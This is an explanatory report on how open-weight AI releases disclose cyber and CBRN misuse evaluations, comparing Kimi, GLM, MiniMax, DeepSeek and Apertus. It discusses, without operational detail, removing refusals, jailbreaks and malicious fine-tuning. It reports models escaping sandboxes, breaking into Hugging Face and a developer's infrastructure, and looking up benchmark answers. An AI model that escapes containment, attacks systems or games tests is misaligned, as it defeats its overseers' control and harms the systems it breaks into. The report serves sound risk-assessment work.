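# What open-weight model releases disclose about cyber and CBRN misuse, and what they leave out

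## What is an open-weight release, and which documents accompany it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers publish a model card, a launch post and a licence with the model, and sometimes a technical report and a safety policy. Until outsiders run their own tests, these documents are most of the public's evidence on whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon.

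A language model's parameters, which engineers usually call its weights, are numbers. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust these numbers to improve its output, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Training is the expensive part, and anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the result for free.

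A hosted service such as ChatGPT runs the model on the company's servers, without giving users the weights. The company can screen questions and answers, check who the customer is, close the account, or replace the model. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on hardware they choose, and the developer can't see how they use it. People usually get weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than 3 million models and that the chip maker Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The largest models need costly hardware, so many customers rent open-weight models from hosting companies, though they can also run the models themselves.

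People often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This omission matters for misuse because outsiders cannot check how much hazardous material the model learned from.

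### How open weights change the risk of misuse

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI took down the download page, every existing copy would still work.

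Safeguards that run on the developer's server are not part of the weights. Companies that host models use classifiers (smaller programs that check for harmful questions and answers), identity checks and staff who watch for abuse. A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, and an honest business may well want to use it, but a malicious user will leave it switched off.

The refusals that a developer trains into a model are part of the weights, so they come with the release, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them. One general way is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If so, a developer can at most make removing them burdensome.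 Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken refusals, sometimes without the user noticing. The original developer's tests do not cover derivative models, which others make from the released weights by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or distilling them (training a new model on the old one's output).

Data filtering removes hazardous material from a model's training data, on the reasoning that teaching a model knowledge it never learned is harder than removing its refusals. Casper and colleagues collect mixed evidence on how well this works. Filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some experiments, but one version of it did little when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. It is less clear whether filtering would work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

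Hosting a model does not make it safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. But a company that hosts its model can see some of those attempts, block the account and fix the weakness. Such control can also hinder legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

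### The release documents

The **model card** is a document that describes what a model is, how its developer tested it and what its limits are. On Hugging Face it is the README file in the model's folder, and the site displays it as the model's front page. In its *Model Cards* guidance, Hugging Face asks for the intended uses and limitations, training details, datasets and evaluation results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. According to ThinkTech's *Model Card Template*, the format's precedents were nutrition labels, datasheets for electronic components and financial disclosures.

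Hugging Face does not require a model card, and a developer who writes one may skip any part of it. Its guide *Building a model card* lists the usual sections, including one on limitations and bias but none on deliberate misuse, so a developer can follow the outline and never mention weapons. Hugging Face's user studies suggest that readers would like more. Readers turned to the section on bias, risks and limitations second, and writers found it the hardest to write. When Hugging Face then gathered the cards on its site, it found that subsections on risks were largely missing.

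Information missing from a developer's model card can also be missing from cards that other companies write for the same model. NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 on its own platform with its own card, which lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA explains on the card that the original does not disclose the pretraining datasets.

A **system card** covers a deployed model together with the filters and monitoring around it, and tends to be longer than a model card. System cards for open-weight models need careful reading, because results the developer obtained with filters running do not describe what a downloader receives.

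The **technical report** is a research paper on how the developer built, trained and evaluated the model. It is a reasonable place to look for the details of a misuse test, such as which version of the model the testers used, with what tools, and over how many attempts, though the developer may not have published them.

The **launch post** announces the model, and much of it is advertising. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, opens with benchmark scores and demonstrations. A model can launch before its weights are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available as a hosted service from 23 October, and the post promised the weights by 4 November. Until the weights were released, outsiders could query the model but not modify it. Maier advises reading the post as a launch post rather than a technical report, though it does contain a section on hacking ability.

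Competitors can at least check the scores in a launch post. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Amazon (2026) ran the same benchmark for the launch of its own open-weight model, Ergo, and got 63.3% for Kimi, which is close enough to make Moonshot's figure believable.

The **licence** sets the legal terms of use. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell the model without paying a fee, subject to commercial conditions. A company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. On misuse, the licence contains only a general requirement to obey applicable laws, with no clause about weapons or cyberattacks. Other licences prohibit particular uses, but their effect is doubtful.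 Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbade.

Finally, some developers have a **safety policy**, often called a frontier safety framework, that sets out in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The test results appear elsewhere, if they are published at all. By mid-2025, Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to publishing one.

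The developer's stated reasons for judging that it may publish the weights are its release rationale. They can appear in any of these documents or in none.

### What misuse evaluations measure

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers write CBRNE, which adds explosives. CBRN and cybersecurity tests produce several kinds of numbers, and the two most often confused are refusal rates and capability evaluation results.

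A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, whether or not it would normally refuse. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 dangerous questions about chemistry and it declines 99 of them, giving a refusal rate of 99%. The developer then switches the refusals off and asks again, and the model answers all 100 correctly, giving a capability score of 100%. The refusal rate is a useful guide to what ordinary customers of a hosted service will get, but the capability score matters far more for a downloadable model, because users can remove the refusals and get all 100 answers. A model card for a downloadable model that gave only the 99% refusal rate would therefore be accurate but misleading.

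Developers can test what a downloader could do with a model in two ways. Safeguard-free testing evaluates the model without the filters or refusals that a downloader could remove. Malicious fine-tuning goes further, with the developer training the model on harmful tasks before release to estimate the most harm an attacker could do with the weights.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. The direct way to measure it is a trial that compares what people achieve with the model to what others achieve with, say, only a search engine. Even a perfect score on dangerous questions does not show uplift, which can be small when the answers are in any university library or when the real obstacle is laboratory skill.

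Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. It differs from uplift because a new model might help a novice much more than a search engine would, yet add little risk if an equally capable model can already be downloaded. Marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline, which is why developers rely on it so heavily when arguing for release.

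A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that triggers extra safeguards or blocks release. A typical threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help towards a known biological weapon. If a hosted model reaches the threshold, the company can add filters and keep offering the model. Such filters are of little use for open weights, so the company has to rely on safeguards built into the model itself or keep the weights private.

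### Who releases the leading models, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Many of them began by building on Meta's open-weight model Llama, and by the end of 2025 they had caught up with or passed their foreign counterparts, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest from the United States is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and NVIDIA in the United States also have current models. Use of open-weight models has grown quickly. Gillin reports that their share of traffic through one gateway service, run by Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

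How far these models trail closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched each model's score on a common index. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on another index at launch. The gap is much wider on very long tasks. In Amazon's internal test of such tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Kimi 13.1, while the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6.

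Open-weight models trail closed models by roughly three to six months overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. These figures count from public releases, and the closed laboratories may have had equally strong models in private for longer. The lag gives a rough idea of how much time defenders have. When a closed developer reports that its newest model has crossed a capability threshold and has released it with extra filters, a model of similar ability without those filters may be available to download within the year.

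## What do release documents say about cyberattacks?

Some developers publish a new model's scores on hacking tests, while others only promise to take the risk seriously. The table compares what four Chinese developers have disclosed about their latest models. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it.

| Model | Type of statement | What the developer disclosed | Weights |
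|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Capability score | 81.0% on an in-house exploit test, against 90.5% for a version trained on more security material | Released in November 2026 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Capability score | 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench | Delayed by two weeks |
| MiniMax, M4 | Findings in words | Serious attacks during testing, and reduced abilities in the public version | Promised after safety evaluations |
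| DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash | General assurance | A company policy that lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess | Released |

DeepSeek discloses the least. It published a policy on systemic risks in early December, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma's (2026) article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Cyberattacks are one of the policy's four subjects, and DeepSeek also sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. But the policy came out more than a month after V4.1-Flash, and it describes what DeepSeek intends to assess rather than reporting test results. Ma also mentions new restrictions at Alibaba and Tencent without describing them.

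Z.ai gave figures when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the model's scores on two benchmarks that measure different skills. In one, CyberGym, a model looks for vulnerabilities in source code and confirms each one by triggering an error. This proves the flaw is real, but crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it.

ExploitBench covers more of the steps toward taking control of a program. According to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, it grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to arbitrary code execution, which means running whatever code the attacker chooses. A model can earn a fair score without achieving that last step. In government tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so it got further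 than K3, but the score doesn't show how many programs it could take over. The strongest closed models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 76% and 78%.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls because it considered the model so good at hacking. For a downloadable model, such a delay helps only if the safety work changes the weights themselves.

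### How Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking ability

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training its predecessor, Kimi K3, much further. Language models first learn from an enormous range of text (pretraining), then from more selective material (mid-training). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Moonshot AI reports that it ran reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro across hundreds of fields, with substantially more computing power than before.

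As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems generous, since someone chose to include the security tasks, though perhaps to teach the model to write safer code.

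For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect on an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers) and Node.js (a program that runs web applications). The model works as an agent, so it can use tools and act over many steps. It receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The software's usual defences against exploits stay on, and the model gets no credit for partial success.

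*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for four models. The last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

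Moonshot removed the data it believed had caused Kimi's score to rise 57 percentage points from K3 to the unfiltered version. The removal lowered the score by only 9.5 points, so about five-sixths of the rise remained in the released model.

Most of the gain seems to come from general programming skill. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves in unusual conditions and keep trying after failures, and ordinary software work exercises the same abilities. The filter may also have missed some relevant material, since an exercise in fixing a memory error can teach a good deal about exploiting one, even if it isn't labelled as security training. And K3's pretraining came before both filtered stages, so anything it learned about hacking during pretraining remained.

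If general skill is the main cause, Moonshot cannot take this method much further without removing ordinary programming tasks, and programming is a large part of what customers want from the model. This fits Casper and colleagues' doubts about filtering hacking knowledge and quantifies them for a leading model.

The unfiltered version of Kimi scored above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the filtered version that was released scored below it. Someone looking for an open-weight model to write exploits could already have downloaded one that did slightly better on this test, which suggests that publishing Kimi's weights added little risk. But this argument depends on a gap of 4.7 points, and Moonshot itself tested its competitor's model.

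### What Moonshot's scores leave open

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or run them on another model. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test may have only 21 tasks, or a multiple such as 42. If it has 21, the data removal lowered Kimi's score by two tasks, and the difference from DeepSeek was one task.

Chance could easily produce differences that small. On a 21-task test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92% for the released model and from about 71% to 97% for the unfiltered one. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest because both versions attempted the same tasks, but it would still be weak evidence that the removal had any effect. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is too large to dismiss as chance. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears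 grow* (2026) describes the unfiltered build only as "a similar version", and any other difference between the two versions could also affect the scores.

Allowing three attempts makes the two versions look more alike. If every task were equally hard, a model that succeeded in about 42% of single attempts would solve about 81% of the tasks within three, while one that succeeded in 54% would solve about 90%. The gap would shrink from 12 points to nine or ten. But three attempts are few for estimating misuse, because attackers who run the model on their own hardware can let it try hundreds of times. With that many attempts, the difference between the two versions might almost disappear.

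The choice of vulnerabilities also affects the score. Because the model gets a hint, the test measures how well it exploits a flaw more than how well it finds one. Once a flaw is public, explanations of it often appear online, sometimes with a working exploit. Constantin notes that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers on the internet. If K3.1 Pro could reach such explanations, or had been trained on them, part of its 81% would come from using them. That would still help an attacker, since many organisations are slow to install updates, but the score would overestimate what the model can do with a flaw that nobody has described.

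A high score here does not imply similar success on other tests. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but in the government tests it never achieved arbitrary code execution in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The targets, hints and number of attempts all affect how hard an exploit test is. Readers can compare the four scores in the table with each other, but not Kimi's 81.0% with GLM-5.3's 54.4%.

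The largest gap is that Moonshot does not report whether further training on freely available exploits and security exercises would restore the lost ability. Malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI tried on gpt-oss before releasing it, would test this. For Kimi, the unfiltered version's 90.5% gives a rough idea of what a downloader might recover, though a team that trained the model specifically for hacking could do better.

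Kimi K3.1 Pro's size offers some protection against misuse. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A lone attacker could not run the model on a home computer, let alone retrain it, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware and a government could buy it.

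Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A benchmark table released with them lists the DeepSeek build in Moonshot's comparisons as V4.1-Flash-1017. If Moonshot used the same build in its exploit test, anyone repeating the comparison would know which version to use, but would still need the tasks. The weights are more useful because they let outsiders run their own tests. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, in attacks on three simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

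### What MiniMax disclosed about M4

MiniMax launched M4 as a hosted service on 3 December 2026. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, the company plans to publish the weights once its own staff and outside evaluators have tested the model's safety, and it hopes this will take only a few weeks. It has reduced some cybersecurity abilities in the public version and will offer a separate "Cyber edition" only to approved institutions. Ma adds that these will be research institutions in China.

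MiniMax opens its launch post by placing M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models in coding, chip design, finance and several other fields. That list omits cybersecurity, but the company's statements about hacking, as Ma reports them, are more alarming than anything Moonshot disclosed. MiniMax says that during testing and reinforcement learning, M4 found and repaired numerous serious flaws in widely used open-source software. These flaws were previously unreported and had no fixes, whereas Moonshot's test used vulnerabilities that were already public.

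M4 also combined several vulnerabilities to break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run untrusted programs. It gained higher access rights on machines outside the sandbox and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure, and the company strengthened its defences as a result. Ma does not report whether testers had asked the model to try this. This matters because an unprompted attack would show that MiniMax had trouble controlling the model, as well as that the model was capable of the attack.

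MiniMax concedes that M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign systems, according to *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (Antipov, 2026). That comparison covers general ability, so it does not establish how M4 ranks at hacking.

Two sources credit different MiniMax models with breaking cryptographic schemes. Ma writes that M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes similar results to a separate model, MIM, which MiniMax described in a research post on 20 November. MIM produced practical attacks on several schemes, including candidates in competitions run by the US standards agency NIST. It also solved 55 of 94 previously unsolved puzzles in a public challenge based on the McEliece encryption system. MiniMax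 stresses that these were competition and research designs and did not include AES, RSA or SHA-256, the standards that protect most data in practice.

CoinLab is a cryptocurrency news site that relies partly on other outlets, so its account is not conclusive. M4 and MIM may each have achieved such results, or Ma may have credited M4 with MIM's work. The distinction matters to the public because MiniMax plans to release M4's weights but is keeping MIM private and requiring outside researchers to apply for access.

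MiniMax's account gives a better sense than a percentage would of how much damage the model could do, but it lacks a comparison like Moonshot's. Ma reports no scores for M4 from before and after MiniMax reduced its abilities, so the size of the reduction is unclear. The method is also unclear, and it will matter once people can download the weights, because trained refusals are easier to remove than missing skills are to restore. The evaluations MiniMax has promised could answer this if the evaluators test the version it will publish, without its server-side filters.

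### Why the same score can be a selling point and a risk

Z.ai called its announcement "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The title advertises the same hacking skill that led Z.ai to delay releasing the weights. These choices are consistent because programmers have to find vulnerabilities to repair them, just as attackers do to exploit them. Security staff also write exploits themselves, to show that a flaw needs urgent repair. Developers can measure the skill with a benchmark, but they can't learn from the result who will use it.

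A company that hosts its model can try to sell the model's cyber capabilities to defenders while keeping attackers out, but with open weights, everyone gets the same file. This is why AISI describes the open release of highly cyber-capable models as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". MiniMax is trying to keep defenders and attackers separate by releasing two editions. This works only if the Cyber edition stays with the institutions that receive it and downloaders can't rebuild it from the public version.

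Developers also compare their models with closed ones, and the result they want depends on what they are arguing. When they advertise a model, they want it to beat the best closed models, as GLM-5.3 narrowly did on CyberGym, scoring 84.5% to Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. When they justify publishing weights, it helps to show that the model is behind. Moonshot stressed that Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that its release would therefore not give attackers a new level of ability.

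Incentives also affect how well companies test their models. A company advertising a model has good reason to run it at full effort with the best tools, as Moonshot did on most of its general benchmarks. In a risk assessment, a low score is more convenient, and the easiest way to get one is to test half-heartedly. High scores may soon have legal consequences too, because China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help discover vulnerabilities a week before the Kimi launch, according to AsiaOne. A low hacking score therefore deserves more suspicion than a high one, and how far to trust it depends on how hard the testers tried. Moonshot's figures are fairly believable, since a company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to publish a score of 81%.

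In its launch post, Moonshot advertises a coding score for Kimi within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's and reassures readers that Kimi's hacking ability remains behind that of the best closed models. Moonshot's own test suggests that coding and hacking ability grow together, so further coding improvements will make that reassurance harder to give.

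## What do release documents say about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons?

Statements about CBRN weapons rest on indirect evidence, because developers cannot let a tester make and release a nerve agent to find out whether a model's instructions work. They can test hacking ability directly, since an exploit either takes control of a program or fails. About CBRN risk, a developer can offer, from weakest to strongest, an assurance without figures, a refusal rate, a score on a knowledge test, or a study of uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

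The label "CBRN" can make a test sound broader than it was. The four kinds of weapon present different obstacles. Nuclear material is very hard to obtain, for instance, while growing a pathogen takes specialised equipment and laboratory skill. A biology test therefore provides little evidence about radiological weapons, and a developer that names all four kinds should specify which ones it tested.

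Maier's summary of the Kimi K3.1 Pro launch post describes the exploit test in detail but mentions no CBRN weapons test. Such a test would be useful because the extra training raised hacking ability as a by-product and may also have raised knowledge useful for making weapons. Moonshot AI reports "consistent gains in every domain" from its reinforcement learning, and the benchmark chart in its launch post includes science. Moonshot could test whether weapons knowledge rose by giving K3 and K3.1 Pro the same questions on dangerous biology and chemistry, much as it gave both models the same exploit tasks.

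### Assurances and refusal rates

Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 is a well-known example of an assurance. Under the heading CBRNE, Meta says it used expert-designed evaluations to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks with chemical and biological weapons. It gives no scores and does not describe the questions. The heading also covers radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but the description of the tests does not mention them. Readers also can't tell whether Meta tested a version that would refuse to answer, which matters a great deal for a model they can download.

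DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and in September its researchers published a safety evaluation with their Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They tested the model in many languages with harmful requests from public benchmarks and their own collection. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They judged R1's own safety to be moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and considerably better when DeepSeek's risk control system screened the conversations.

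One of the public benchmarks, HarmBench, includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, so the evaluation touched on two of the four domains. But it measured how safely R1 responded, not how much R1 could contribute to a weapon once someone had removed its refusals, and it included no trial with people. The better of the two ratings does not apply to the downloaded model. The researchers warn in general terms that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning can undo its protections. They published this warning eight months after the weights became available.

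Apertus 1.5, a pair of Swiss models released in October 2026, became far more likely to refuse requests during training but kept their hazardous knowledge, which illustrates how little a refusal rate reveals about what a model knows. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both models after successive stages of training. Between the first and last of these stages, the 8-billion-parameter model went from refusing 3.6% of requests that look harmful but are mostly innocent to refusing 81.5%. Its score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, went from 51.7% to 53.4%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.6% and the WMDP score from 54.6% to 56.9%.

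A refusal rate also depends heavily on how testers ask. The finished 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of harmful requests when testers made them directly, and with 31.5% when they used jailbreaks written by people.

### What knowledge tests add

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions published in 2024. The questions cover knowledge that someone might need to prepare an attack, but don't ask for the most dangerous details. Xu and colleagues' version compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model cannot lower its score by declining to respond.

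The test covers less than its name suggests. Of its 3,668 questions, 1,987 are about cybersecurity, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry. None are about radiological or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues give one overall score for each model. If that score weights every question equally, more than half of it comes from cybersecurity questions and only about a ninth from chemistry. A model could become much better at dangerous chemistry with little change in its overall score, so separate scores for each subject would be more useful.

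Comparing models gives some idea of marginal risk. The final Apertus models scored 53.5% and 56.7%, where guessing would give about 25%. Their predecessors scored 51.4% and 54.9%, and Xu and colleagues report that the rise accompanied an improvement in general ability. Meta's Llama 3.3, which the public had been able to download since December 2024, scored 57.1%, so by this measure Apertus 1.5 gave the public no new capability.

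However, choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than planning a procedure or working out why it failed, so a high score proves little. A low score is more informative, since a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to be a good guide. Even this evidence is less useful when developers withhold the scores. In the technical report for Gemma 3, an earlier model from 2025, Google describes multiple-choice tests covering all four CBRN domains but reports only that the models' knowledge was low. The tests cover more domains than WMDP does, but without the scores, readers can do little to check Google's conclusion.

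### Measuring uplift in people

None of these methods measures uplift directly. Trials that measure it are rare and often small. A 2024 RAND study compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant difference between those with a language model and those without.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 527 non-experts and 67 expert assessors. The researchers, most of them from Amazon, tested an unreleased model that they do not name. They invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Participants needed limited relevant knowledge, which for biology meant at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but no completed degree in the field.

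Each participant planned an attack in one of the four domains, using a scenario that set the target, weapon and budget. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. The nuclear scenario involved obtaining and smuggling material, so even this study did not test help with building a nuclear bomb.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- People in the first group planned for a day with ordinary internet search.
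- The second group planned for a day with the model.
- The third group planned with internet search on the first day and used the model to revise their plans on the second.

At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. They scored each stage for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

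Gupta and colleagues defined material uplift in advance. The model had to improve scores on at least one measure by a tenth of the scale or more, and the difference had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The improvement also had to appear both among people who started with the model and among those who used it to revise. The table gives the results. The likelihoods are for plans made with the model, and each is the lowest average estimate from any group of assessors.

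| Domain | Instructions rated expert-level | Estimated likelihood of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why a capability score cannot replace a trial. Assessors rated the model's instructions expert-level about equally often in the two domains, but people with the model wrote materially better plans only in the radiological one. In chemistry, people with a search engine apparently did about as well. A developer that tested only the quality of the model's answers would therefore have reported similar risks for both. Many developers test only biology and would have missed the radiological domain, the only one where the model made a material difference.

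The model may have given some help despite the finding of "no material uplift". In biology, 49 people planned from the start with the model and 90 without it. A comparison of groups that size would usually detect a difference of about half a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one, especially after correction for many comparisons. The standard for material uplift was also strict, because it required both operational and technical uplift. In chemistry, people who revised with the model improved the operational side of their plans, but Gupta and colleagues found no technical uplift, so the result did not count as material.

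The revision results, by contrast, may overstate the model's uplift. People who revised their plans had a second day to work on them, and no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started with a search engine does not have this problem. It also showed uplift in the radiological domain, which makes that finding more convincing.

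Nobody carried out the plans, so the likelihoods in the table are experts' predictions. An attacker with a good plan may still fail to obtain materials or make mistakes in the laboratory. The study also did not include people with substantial training, and a model that is of little use to a beginner could still save a trained chemist months of work.

The study compares the model with a search engine, not with other language models, so it does not measure marginal risk. To measure that, researchers would need to add a group using the best open-weight model already available.

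After the radiological result, the developers added training data to address the problem and updated the system that moderates the model's conversations. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence for a hosted model, but a developer of open weights would have to repeat the test without moderation, preferably after also trying to reverse the training.

### How the Apertus team tested models without refusals

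Few developers can recruit hundreds of people for each release. Xu and colleagues on the Apertus 1.5 team, which was led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, used a cheaper method. They removed the refusals from their own models, as a downloader could, and had people examine what the models then produced.

The team tested every candidate for release in this way, alongside the normal version. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which they included because it has relatively little training data. Over several conversations with the normal version, they played a malicious user who pretended to have innocent reasons for asking. The people deciding on the release received the full results and a recommendation from the safety and security lead. A single serious and likely risk could block publication.

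The team also gave outside organisations early access. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for CBRN protection, received the models to assess their weapons knowledge. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland looked at hacking. The team gave outside evaluators the versions without refusals so they could examine roughly what a malicious user would have.

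With their refusals removed, the models produced realistic-looking recipes for CBRNE weapons. None of the recipes the testers examined was enough on its own for someone to make the weapon at home, and none went beyond what is available on the web. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "concept collapse", which apparently means that the models blur distinct ideas together. The normal versions refused less often in Serbian, but the team did not think this changed the risk. In a separate test of military and other dual-use knowledge, neither version produced anything useful.

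Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use for hacking, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. They were also too poor at producing output in a fixed format for an attacker to automate them. The safety team concluded that neither the weapons results nor the hacking results should prevent release.

A developer writing only for publicity would probably have left out the awkward finding about realistic-looking recipes. But several parts of the evaluation are narrower than they first appear.

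The Apertus team marks CBRNE as evaluated in its summary of the risks. Its scenario was a moderately skilled attacker making a weapon at home, and it excluded biological and nuclear weapons because of the equipment and materials needed to make them. That left chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. Most other developers who test only part of CBRN choose biology. The WMDP score covers some biological knowledge, but the team does not report examining whether the models could help someone produce a pathogen.

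Xu and colleagues summarise Orange Cyberdefense's outside evaluation but report no findings from Spiez Laboratory, the outside evaluator whose judgement would carry the most weight on weapons. Giving experts access is good procedure, but it does not show that they reached a favourable verdict. Xu and colleagues also do not state how many weapons requests they tried. They keep the detailed criteria private because these could help an attacker, though other researchers can ask for the review report.

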